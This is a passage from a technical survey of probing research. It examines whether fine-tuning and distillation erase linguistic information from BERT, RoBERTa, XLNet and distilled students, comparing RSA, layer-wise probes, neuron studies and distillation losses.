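| RSA score | | 1.0 | −0.2 |

In Model A, every similarity has fallen by 0.1, but the pattern is the same, so the score is 1. Rotating all of a model's vectors together also leaves the score at 1, because the angles between them don't change. In Model B, "dog" is now close to "ran" instead of "cat", so the original pattern no longer holds.

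RSA needs no labels or training, but a low score doesn't show which information changed or whether the change matters. To reduce the effect of chance differences, Merchant and colleagues pre-trained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on all three tasks and averaged the scores.

Fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers. Outside the last layer, fine-tuning on MNLI changed the model least, with an RSA score of 0.84 even at layer 11. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged, while the parsing model diverged from layer 4 or 5. The training method may explain part of this pattern, since updates tend to be largest in the layers nearest the task head.

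Merchant and colleagues then tested whether the tasks needed these changes by freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning. MNLI accuracy didn't drop significantly unless they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD performance dropped when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance dropped with fewer layers frozen than that. They also removed upper layers before fine-tuning. Three remaining layers were enough for performance comparable to the full model on MNLI, and five on SQuAD, while parsing needed more.

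The parsing result surprised them because probes find so much syntax in the original BERT. But an edge probe only labels links, while a parser must also find them. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which tests how well links can be found, reached a UUAS of only about 80 with BERT-base.

In the last experiment, fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD had changed the hidden states much more for inputs from the same dataset than for Wikipedia sentences. Probing experiments usually take labelled sentences from treebanks of news or web text and feed them in one at a time instead of in pairs, so they may underestimate how much fine-tuning has changed the hidden states for the text the model will actually process. Merchant and colleagues measured the change only with RSA, so it remains uncertain whether linguistic information also declines more on the task's own text. An engineer can check by parsing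 a sample of that text automatically and probing the model on it before and after fine-tuning.

### Probing BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet layer by layer

*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) shows the top-layer loss more clearly. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six GLUE tasks, with three runs each, and trained a separate linear probe on every layer. The probes predicted parts of speech, chunks (short phrases such as noun groups) and semantic tags, and the results were consistent across all three.

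BERT kept this information in full up to layer 9. Above that, the loss depended on the fine-tuning task. It was large after SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of film reviews) and QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question). The upper layers preserved the information after three other tasks, on sentence similarity, paraphrase and inference. These three have the smallest training sets of the six, which may explain the difference, as discussed in the next section.

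MNLI was an exception, with scores beginning to decline somewhere between layers 5 and 7. This is hard to reconcile with Merchant and colleagues' finding that MNLI changed BERT least. The two groups used different measures, which may explain the discrepancy. Cosine similarities depend mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most, so an RSA score can stay high while information in other directions becomes harder to decode.

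Fine-tuning reduced probing accuracy more in RoBERTa and XLNet than in BERT, and the decline began at an earlier layer, layer 5. In the upper layers, accuracy dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet. Yet the best layer of each fine-tuned model scored less than 2% below the best layer of the original.

Fayyaz and colleagues found a similar shift with online codelengths. They fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, a related model that learns in pre-training to spot replaced words, on MNLI, and calculated the compression ratio *c* at each layer ℓ before and after. They summarised each model by its centre of gravity:

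Σ ℓ·c(ℓ) / Σ c(ℓ)

The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by compression. In most cases it moved towards the earlier layers, which the paper attributes to a significant loss in the final layers. The centre of gravity alone can't establish this, since a gain in the lower layers would move it in the same direction. XLNet's upper layers changed far more by RSA than those of the other two models, and ELECTRA changed only slightly.

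### Single neurons and removed layers

Durrani and colleagues also examined individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the hidden states. With 768 numbers at each of 13 layers, there are 9,984 per token. They trained a linear probe on all of them, ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, and trained new probes on only the top 5% or only the bottom 5%. These are the part-of-speech accuracies for the original models and after three of the tasks:

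| Fine-tuned on | BERT, top | BERT, bottom | RoBERTa, top | RoBERTa, bottom | XLNet, top | XLNet, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 96.0 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| MNLI | 95.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 84.8 | 94.9 | 41.1 |
| QNLI | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 84.3 | 94.7 | 10.3 |
| SST-2 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 60.4 | 95.0 | 35.2 |

Before fine-tuning, even the least useful neurons supported a good part-of-speech probe, so the information was highly redundant. It stayed redundant in BERT after fine-tuning. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the most useful neurons remained almost as informative, but the least useful ones lost much of their information. The most useful neurons also shifted from the higher layers to the lower ones in these two models, but not in BERT. Durrani and colleagues suggest that XLNet loses more information because it stores each property in fewer neurons to begin with.

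Durrani and colleagues then removed either the top or the bottom six layers and measured performance on the GLUE tasks. Without the bottom layers, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4 to 61.6 and XLNet's from 86.0 to 68.1, while BERT's fell only from 84.0 to 78.4. Removing the top layers lowered each model's MNLI accuracy by less than three points. They attribute BERT's smaller drop to its upper layers, which still contain linguistic information, while RoBERTa's mostly don't.

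This evidence is weaker than that from the layer-by-layer probes, because removing the bottom layers also gives the remaining ones an input they never received in pre-training, which could itself lower performance. The explanation also doesn't fit every result. On QNLI, removing the bottom layers lowered XLNet's score by 7.4 points, exactly as much as BERT's, even though QNLI was the task on which fine-tuning had made XLNet's bottom neurons useless to the part-of-speech probe.

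### Sentence features in the CLS vector

The studies discussed so far probed words and phrases. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2020) probed for 68 properties of whole sentences, such as length, the depth of the parse tree and the share of words that are adverbs. The probe was a linear regression on the CLS vector of each layer, scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true values. For the original BERT, the correlation averaged 0.69 over properties and layers. Many of the properties depend on sentence length, and predicting from length alone gave a correlation of 0.38.

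BERT was fine-tuned on native-language identification, in which a model guesses a writer's first language from a sentence written in English. Each of ten models had to distinguish Italian speakers from speakers of one other language. Accuracy ranged from 70.0% for Spanish to 85.7% for Korean.

After fine-tuning, the correlations fell, mostly in the higher layers, and they fell further when the other language was close to Italian. These are the drops at the last layer for three of the models:

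| Feature | Korean | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| Variety of word forms | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

All ten datasets contained the same number of essays, so the amount of text can't easily explain the difference. Miaschi and colleagues think that BERT needs more task-specific information to separate similar languages and stores it at the expense of general information.

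Many of the drops were not statistically significant, including the drop of 0.20 for word forms in the Spanish model, although that model's much smaller drop for sentence length was significant. The results are therefore better evidence of a general decline than of what happens to any one feature. The losses were most consistent for verb tense, especially third-person present forms such as "walks". All these results are for the CLS vector, which the task head uses directly, so they may not apply to the vectors of ordinary words.

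Miaschi and colleagues also compared sentences that the fine-tuned models classified correctly with those they got wrong. For most features that differed between the two groups, the probes made smaller errors on the correctly classified sentences, even though these were longer. The pattern was at least as strong with the original BERT's vectors. Some sentences may be easier for both the probe and the classifier, so the pattern doesn't show that the models relied on the features.

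### Parse trees during fine-tuning

In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) tracked how BERT's syntactic information changed during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks for three passes over the data, with five seeds per task, and saved ten checkpoints per pass. At each checkpoint, they trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probes on layer 7, where the original BERT-base had scored best.

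Fine-tuning on dependency or constituency parsing raised the scores sharply within the first few checkpoints, and the gain lasted. Constituency parsing did this even though its task head only labeled each word and never built a tree. With part-of-speech tagging, UUAS kept falling as the model learned to tag words with 97% accuracy. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues explain that nearby words are enough to determine most tags, so the task depends little on preserving the structure of the whole sentence.

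They describe syntactic information as "preserved" after the other three tasks: semantic role labelling, question answering and paraphrase identification. The correlations were stable, but UUAS fell in all three, so "preserved" describes the correlations better than UUAS. With semantic role labelling, UUAS fell by about 12 points right at the start. For comparison, BERT-base scored about 31 points higher in Hewitt and Manning's experiment than a baseline that links each word to the next.

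Pérez-Mayos and colleagues say their results don't confirm Merchant and colleagues' conclusion. The disagreement over question answering is partly about metrics, since both groups found UUAS fell more than the correlations. The largest losses came from fine-tuning on tagging and role labelling, which Merchant and colleagues didn't test. Because the probes used only layer 7, they can't show whether the trees became harder to recover from every layer or were still easy to recover from, say, layer 5.

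Fine-tuning can also remove much more syntactic information if the task makes word order useless. In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) continued BERT's word-prediction training on text with scrambled word order. Structural-probe scores got steadily worse, and Gauthier and Levy conclude that this training discarded much, but not all, of BERT's syntactic information. Structural probes can therefore detect such losses, so insensitivity to them doesn't explain the mostly small changes after MNLI and SQuAD.

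### How both conclusions can be true

"No catastrophic forgetting" and "forgotten in the higher layers" describe results from probes with different inputs. The difference is clearest in XLNet, whose upper layers lost more than 70% of their accuracy on linguistic labels while its best layer lost less than 2%. A probe using every layer would therefore show almost no change, while a probe using only the last layer would show a large drop. BERT follows the same pattern, with a smaller loss in its upper layers.

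| Study | Input to the probe | Loss in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant and colleagues, edge probes | mix of all layers | at most 2.9 F1 points |
| Durrani and colleagues | each layer separately | mostly above layer 9, but earlier after MNLI |
| Miaschi and colleagues | CLS vector of each layer | up to 0.21 in correlation at the last layer |
| Pérez-Mayos and colleagues | layer 7 | about 12 UUAS points after role labelling, less after paraphrase identification |

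An engineer who wants to add a second task head to the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT should look at results for that layer. If the new head can use a middle layer or a mix of layers, the edge-probe results are more useful, at least when BERT was fine-tuned on tasks like MNLI and SQuAD. After fine-tuning on tagging or role labelling, layer 7 may also have lost syntactic information, so the engineer should test it separately.

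These studies date from 2019 to 2021 and cover encoders released between 2018 and 2020. BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base all have 12 layers of the same width, yet fine-tuning affected them at different depths and to very different degrees. An engineer therefore can't assume that a newer encoder such as ModernBERT keeps its information up to layer 9 as BERT does, and would have to repeat the layer-by-layer comparison on that model.

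## Finding out why a probe's score fell

A probe may score lower on a fine-tuned BERT than on the original for at least five reasons. Fine-tuning may have erased the information, or the information may remain in another layer, in other tokens' vectors, in a form that a linear probe can't read, or in a form that takes more labelled data to learn. Changing one part of the probe at a time should give different results depending on which explanation is correct.

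| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Another layer | The score holds or rises at a different layer | Probe every layer |
| Other tokens | The drop shrinks when the probe can use all the tokens | Compare the CLS vector with averaged or weighted vectors |
| Non-linear form | A larger probe drops less than a linear one | Run both probes on both models |
| Too little probe data | The drop shrinks as the probe gets more labels | Plot the score against the number of labels |
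| Erased | The drop survives all four changes | None that is conclusive |

A fine-tuned encoder probably retains some trace of the whole sentence, so "erased" here means beyond the reach of any practical probe.

Each test has to include the original model, because a larger probe may score higher on both models. Suppose a linear probe for dependencies at layer 12 scores 95 on the original model and 88 on the fine-tuned one, and a larger probe scores 92 on the fine-tuned model. If the larger probe scores 99 on the original, the drop is still seven points, and a change in the form of the information explains none of it. If it scores 95 on the original, the drop is three points, so the change in form explains four of the seven points and the other three need another explanation.

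### Another layer

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) tested this explanation on image classifiers. Learning a second task cut one network's accuracy on the first task from 87% to 48%. A linear model trained on the networks' internal activations recovered much of the lost accuracy, and for two architectures it came within about a percentage point of the original. It relied mostly on the final layers before the second task but used earlier layers afterwards.

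The earlier layers may have held the information all along, so it did not necessarily move. If it had moved, the score of some layer would have risen. This can be checked for BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, because Fayyaz and colleagues published the compression ratio at every layer before and after fine-tuning on MNLI. A higher ratio means the information is easier to decode.

In BERT, compression for dependencies fell at every layer from 1 to 12. The best layer's compression fell from 15.25 to 13.81, and the last layer's from 11.06 to 9.76. The centre of gravity shifted towards the earlier layers only because the upper layers lost more, so these figures are not evidence that dependency information moved down. In XLNet, by contrast, entity types did become easier to decode from the middle layers. Compression rose at layers 4 to 9, for example from 14.29 to 15.61 at layer 7, while it halved at the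 last layer.

These are the compression ratios at the last layer, before and after fine-tuning:

| Property | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 11.06 → 9.76 | 7.26 → 3.08 | 13.62 → 11.98 |
| Entity types | 15.64 → 13.60 | 10.84 → 5.38 | 14.10 → 11.21 |
| Semantic roles | 11.46 → 10.58 | 8.40 → 4.60 | 12.47 → 11.32 |
| Coreference | 4.09 → 3.67 | 2.82 → 2.01 | 4.76 → 4.26 |
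| Relations | 2.57 → 2.69 | 2.33 → 1.71 | 2.57 → 2.30 |

For every property except relations, XLNet's last layer ended up with a lower ratio than its word embeddings. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet loses the most linguistic information in its final layers. Someone who can choose the layer might still prefer XLNet, since the ratio at its best layer for dependencies fell less (from 14.13 to 13.54) than at BERT's. The table gives one figure per layer with no spread across fine-tuning runs, so small changes, such as BERT's gain on relations, may be noise.

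A lower compression ratio also doesn't identify the cause, since it falls whether the probe ends up less accurate or only learns more slowly.

### Other tokens

Fine-tuning can change how much the CLS vector collects from the rest of the sentence. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, compared it with the average of all the hidden states in the sentence. They trained 390 linear probes on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. One of their tasks was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. These are the changes in accuracy after fine-tuning, in points, averaged over layers 7 to 12:

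| Model | CoLA, CLS | CoLA, average | SST-2, CLS | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

After BERT is fine-tuned on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, a probe reading the CLS vector gets better at detecting swapped words. Most of this gain disappears when the probe reads the average of the token vectors, so other tokens already held much of the information. Changes in attention support this interpretation. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA with a task head on the first token (its equivalent of CLS), that token's attention spread over many more tokens in the last three layers. The attention changed little when the task head used the averaged vectors.

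The losses after fine-tuning on SST-2, the film-review task, are harder to explain this way. When the probe gets the averaged vectors, 70% of the drop remains in BERT and about half remains in ALBERT.

A small drop can also mean that the vectors held little information about the property before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy at detecting reversed clauses fell by 3.83 points with averaged vectors but by only 0.63 with the first token. RoBERTa has no sentence-level pre-training task, and its first token already did poorly on this property before fine-tuning.

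Averaging token vectors is an imperfect test because it dilutes information that only a few tokens hold. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) measured how much each token contributed to a probe's decision on the original BERT. When two words had been swapped, the probe relied heavily on the vectors of those two words. In a sentence of 20 tokens, each of these vectors makes up only 5% of the average. Word endings such as "-s" and "-ed" contributed most to predicting verb tense, and the full stop and the closing token retained information about sentence length that other tokens lost. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token is therefore a better test than a plain average.

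Mosbach and colleagues also reattached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned encoders. Fine-tuning increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts words. The increase was larger for SST-2 than for CoLA and came mostly from the last encoder layers. But the word-prediction layer was trained on the original model's hidden states, so it could fail on the new ones even if they contained the same information in a different form. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether fine-tuning removed the linguistic knowledge or only made it no longer linearly separable.

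### A form that a linear probe can't read

Retraining the probe rules out a linear rearrangement of the hidden states as the cause of any remaining drop in score. If a linear map can turn the new hidden states back into the old ones, a linear probe trained on the new ones can do as well as before, because a linear map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) fitted such maps to image classifiers that had learned several tasks in turn. The maps restored many of the features that seemed to have disappeared, though less reliably as the number of later tasks grew. A simple non-linear map did not do significantly better.

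A probe trained on the original model sometimes still works on the modified one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base language models to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to distilled and instruction-tuned versions. The direction separating the two kinds of prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet on the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by −0.011 to +0.027. A large change in the vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost information.

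An MLP probe might recover some of the lost score by memorising words, so both it and the linear probe need a control task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's and calls the result the linear separability gap. For English inflections and dictionary forms, the gap was near zero or negative at most layers of most of the models tested, including GPT-2 and Llama 3. The MLP's occasional gains in accuracy seemed to come from memorisation. These results make it less likely that a pre-trained model encodes these properties non-linearly, but fine-tuning could still make the encoding non-linear.

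### Distances between labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, proposed a way to study the arrangement of the vectors without choosing a type of probe. Their algorithm groups labelled vectors into clusters:

1. Start with every vector as its own cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measured between their centres.
3. Merge them, unless the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label.
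4. Repeat until no more merges are possible.

Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do. A cluster's convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. If two hulls don't overlap, a flat boundary can separate them. The algorithm uses linear programming to check whether such a boundary exists.

In the earlier XOR example, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) have label 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have label 1. The algorithm can merge the first pair, whose hull is the line between them. It can't then merge the second pair, because the line between those points crosses the first line. This leaves three clusters for two labels, which means no single flat boundary separates the labels. If there are exactly as many clusters as labels, a flat boundary can separate every pair of labels.

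The algorithm also measures the gap between two clusters with a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary farthest from the nearest points on either side.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) applied this method to five sizes of BERT. Fine-tuning usually simplified the arrangement of the vectors when the probe tested the same property that the model was fine-tuned on. In BERT-tiny, which has two layers and 128 numbers per vector, the vectors for 17 part-of-speech labels formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. In BERT-base, labels for words and word pairs were already separable, and fine-tuning moved them further apart.

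Much of the overall layout of the labels survived fine-tuning. For each version of BERT-base, Zhou and Srikumar listed the distances between all pairs of labels. The correlation between the lists from before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.5, even in the higher layers. They interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning preserves much of the pre-trained information, although particular labels could still move a lot at a correlation of 0.5.

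In their most useful experiment for explaining a drop in a probe's score, they fine-tuned BERT-base on one task and probed it for another. The probe assigned each preposition one of 40 function labels, which distinguish, for example, "at" marking a time ("at noon") from "at" marking a place ("at school").

| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from their nearest neighbour | Labels closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
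|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | | | | 87.75 |
| preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| preposition role, a similar task | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same tag, so training on it rewards the encoder for moving them together. Because the probe was an MLP, its 4.5-point drop can't come only from information changing into a form that linear probes can't read. Yet a linear boundary could still separate every pair of labels in the training data. Zhou and Srikumar say that fine-tuning can remove information by changing the distances between labels, but the score may also have fallen because a probe needs more examples to place the boundary correctly when the gaps are smaller.

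Separability is weak evidence here, though. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 769 points into two groups, however they are labeled. The preposition data has 4,282 training examples, or about 107 per label, so a typical pair of labels would be separable even if the labels were random. The part-of-speech data has about 1,000 examples per label, so separating its labels is a harder test.

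Zhou and Srikumar also found one case in which fine-tuning on a task lowered accuracy on that same task. For preposition functions, the four-layer BERT-small fell from 86.26% to 85.08%. The correlation between label distances in the training data and those in the test data had dropped from 0.82 to 0.44, the lowest in the study, and they suggest that this divergence caused the loss. One case can't establish that, especially as the drop in accuracy is small and BERT-base gained almost seven points on preposition roles with a correlation of 0.52. Still, fine-tuning changes the vectors of its training sentences differently from those of new sentences, so a probe should not be trained on sentences used to fine-tune the encoder.

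### Too little probe data

Plotting a probe's results against the number of labels, as Whitney and colleagues do, also shows whether the probe needs more of them. Suppose the original and two fine-tuned models, A and B, give these accuracies:

| Training labels | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88 | 78 | 78 |
| 10,000 | 94 | 89 | 84 |
| 100,000 | 96 | 95.5 | 86 |

With 1,000 labels, probes score about the same on the two fine-tuned models. With 100,000, A has almost caught up with the original model, so its information was still there but took more data to decode. B remains ten points behind and is gaining slowly, so the probe's need for more data is unlikely to explain most of B's loss.

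*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives a procedure for deciding how many labels a comparison needs. The researcher runs both probes on a small pilot dataset, halves the difference between their scores, and puts the result into a formula that bounds how far a probe's performance on new data can differ from its performance in training. The formula gives a recommended number of training examples, which is smaller when the difference is larger. For Model A, this number could be too low, because the pilot would show a ten-point difference that mostly disappears with more data, so it is better treated as a minimum.

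### The amount of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the same task can lower a probe's score slightly or sharply, depending on how long the training lasts. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base on five tasks, using either the full training set or a sample, and trained linear probes on the resulting models. Before fine-tuning, a probe on layer 12 of BERT detected swapped words with 83.23% accuracy. The table shows the change in this accuracy after fine-tuning, in percentage points. In both MRPC and QQP, the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing, and the texts in QQP are questions from the website Quora.

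| Fine-tuned on | Full size | Full set | 7,000 examples | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,600 | −3.87 | | −3.45 | −2.31 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
| QQP | 364,000 | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |

After fine-tuning on the full QQP dataset, the probe's accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy at layer 7 also fell by 12.63 points, so the information had not simply stayed in the middle of the network. Fine-tuning on only 7,000 examples avoided most of the loss.

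Larger datasets provide more varied examples, but they also require more training steps. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT either for one pass over the full QQP data or for the same number of steps on 7,000 repeated examples. The probe's accuracy at layer 12 was 73.25% with the full data and 73.15% with the repeated examples. The result for MNLI was similar, so the number of steps mattered much more than the variety of examples.

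This may explain why Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi found that BERT's upper layers kept their linguistic information after fine-tuning on the three tasks with the smallest training sets. But the task also matters. With 7,000 examples each, fine-tuning on CoLA raised the score by 6 points, while fine-tuning on MNLI lowered it by 9. Comparing tasks fairly therefore requires the same number of fine-tuning steps for each.

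In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason why the number of steps matters. They pre-trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but their hidden states still represented all six as equivalent until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps.

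Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise in the weight updates. If each update moves a weight by about η (the learning rate) in a consistent direction, the weight travels a distance *d* in about *d*/η steps. If the direction is random, the typical distance after *n* steps is only η√*n*, so covering *d* takes about (*d*/η)² steps. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make consistent changes three times faster and random changes nine times faster. Their results at three learning rates matched this prediction. Penalizing movement away from the pre-trained weights delayed or prevented the slow loss.

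They found the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before 100 steps, the model stopped writing French, but its hidden states for French deteriorated only later. It recovered French immediately if French training resumed before that deterioration, but relearned it much less well if training resumed afterwards. Similarly, in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning on random labels suppressed skills in a model's output but hardly affected linear probes for them.

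These experiments used left-to-right models, and the bilingual model kept its original training objective. Fine-tuning BERT for classification replaces its original objective, so it might also damage linguistic information directly, without accumulated noise.

Fine-tuning a model again to see whether its probe scores recover is a useful additional test for erasure, but it needs a control. Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and then on CoLA, and the probe scores reached the level of a model fine-tuned on CoLA alone. When they fine-tuned on QQP and then on the much smaller MRPC, the scores did not recover. The recovery after CoLA could mean that BERT had kept its knowledge of word order, or that it learned word order again from CoLA's ungrammatical sentences. Training an encoder with random weights on CoLA in the same way would show how much a model can learn from CoLA alone.

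### What a failed larger probe shows

If the drop remains at every layer, even with all the tokens, an MLP and plenty of labels, erasure is more plausible but still unproven. A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a vector, and *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) describes training a linear probe as maximizing such a bound. If the best MLP predicts part-of-speech tags no better than their frequencies alone do, the bound is zero bits. Every vector contains at least zero bits, so proving that the information is absent would require an upper bound.

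A larger version of the XOR example shows how a probe can fail even when the hidden state fully determines the label. Suppose the state contains 30 independent random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any 29 of the bits give no information about the label. An MLP with 30 hidden units can represent the rule, but training is unlikely to find it, because a rule that uses only some of the bits predicts no better than guessing and so gives training nothing to build on.

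The experimenter can check what kinds of rearrangement the larger probe can undo, for example by passing the original model's hidden states through a known reversible, non-linear function and training the probe on the output. If the probe recovers the property there but not from the fine-tuned model, rearrangements of that kind are a less likely explanation. If it fails on both, its failure on the fine-tuned model is only weak evidence that fine-tuning erased the information.

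For Pimentel and colleagues, the goal of probing is to find out how much information one can extract from a representation. Even a failed probe is informative for that purpose. For example, if an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, trained on 100,000 labels, could not recover dependencies from layer 12, an engineer planning a task head of that size could rely on the result, even though a different probe might still find the dependencies.

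## Probing distilled BERT models

Fine-tuning doesn't change BERT's architecture, so an experimenter can compare the same layer before and after. A distilled student usually has fewer layers than its teacher, and sometimes shorter vectors, so it is less clear which hidden states to compare. Probing results also depend on whether the student was trained to copy the teacher's predictions, hidden states or attention.

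### The distillation loss

Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The dog ___ the cat", and its vocabulary contains only "chased", "followed" and "table". The teacher gives each word a score called a logit, here 4, 2 and 0. Distillation adds a temperature *T* to the softmax function that turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

| Word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
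|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| followed | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| table | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A higher temperature flattens the distribution but keeps the words in the same order. The two less likely words together have 13% of the probability at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 2, so the student's training depends more on how the teacher ranks them.

The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities *t* and the student's probabilities *s*, both at the same temperature:

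L = −Σᵢ tᵢ log sᵢ

The ordinary training loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the word that actually occurred. Suppose that word is "chased", and two students have logits of (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2) for "chased", "followed" and "table". Both give "chased" a probability of 0.87, so their ordinary loss is the same. At temperature 2, however, the second student's distillation loss is 0.22 bits higher, because it ranks "table" above "followed". A noun like "table" doesn't fit the gap, so the teacher's probabilities contain information about parts of speech that the correct word alone doesn't provide.

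After training, the student runs at temperature 1. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write the usual loss as the ordinary loss on the correct label plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a fixed teacher, this divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so it trains the student in the same way.

### What DistilBERT, TinyBERT and MiniLM copy

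DistilBERT's training combines three losses: the distillation loss, BERT's loss for predicting masked words, and a cosine loss that aligns the direction of the student's hidden states with that of the teacher's. The cosine loss ignores the vectors' lengths.

TinyBERT copies much more of the teacher's internal computation. Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, pair each student layer with a teacher layer and minimise the squared difference between their hidden states:

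MSE(H_S W, H_T)

H_S and H_T are the hidden states of the student and teacher. The learned matrix *W* is needed because their vectors may differ in size: the four-layer TinyBERT has 312 numbers per vector, and BERT-base has 768. TinyBERT also copies the output of the embedding layer and the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. It copies the teacher's predictions only in a second stage, when the teacher is a fine-tuned BERT.

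*MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) trains the student to copy only the attention of the teacher's last layer. For each attention head, the student learns to match a table of attention distributions and a table of similarities between the tokens' value vectors, which are the vectors that attention mixes together. Both tables have one row and one column per token, so the student's vectors can have any size.

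| Student | Predictions | Hidden states | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | yes | direction only | no |
| TinyBERT | in the second stage | yes, through a linear map | yes, in each paired layer |
| MiniLM | no | no | last layer only |

These choices affect what a probe can find. If TinyBERT matched its teacher perfectly, any linear probe that worked on a teacher layer would have an equivalent on the paired student layer, because *W* is linear. But 312 numbers can't reproduce variation in 768 independent directions. The squared error is lowest when the student keeps the directions in which the teacher's vectors vary most, so a property that the teacher encodes in small differences could be lost with little increase in the error.

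MiniLM's training does not directly constrain the student's lower layers, so a property might become decodable at a different depth than in the teacher. Even in the last layer, the student's value vectors can point in different directions from the teacher's and still have exactly the same similarities to one another, because rotating all the vectors together does not change those similarities.

Wang and colleagues compared six-layer versions of all three students on CoLA, the grammaticality task and the one most closely related to grammar. BERT-base scored 58.9, MiniLM 49.2, DistilBERT 43.6 and TinyBERT (without its second stage) 42.8. All three students lost a good deal on CoLA, whereas MiniLM came within half a point of BERT on MNLI. The exact CoLA scores are unreliable, however, as Sanh and colleagues report 51.3 for DistilBERT, almost eight points higher.

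### Inherited weights

DistilBERT normally starts from the weights of every second layer of its teacher. When Sanh and colleagues started it from random weights instead, its average GLUE score fell by 3.69 points, more than when they removed the distillation loss (2.96), the cosine loss (1.46) or the masked-word loss (0.31). A property that a probe finds in DistilBERT may therefore come from the teacher's weights or from copying the teacher's behaviour.

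Separating the two takes four models with the same architecture. Suppose a dependency probe gives these scores:

| Training | Random starting weights | Teacher's starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 80 | 88 |
| Text and distillation losses | 84 | 89 |

Imitation adds four points when the model starts from random weights, but only one when it starts from the teacher's weights. An experimenter who trained only the models that scored 80 and 89 might attribute the whole nine-point difference to imitation.

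### Comparing a student with its teacher

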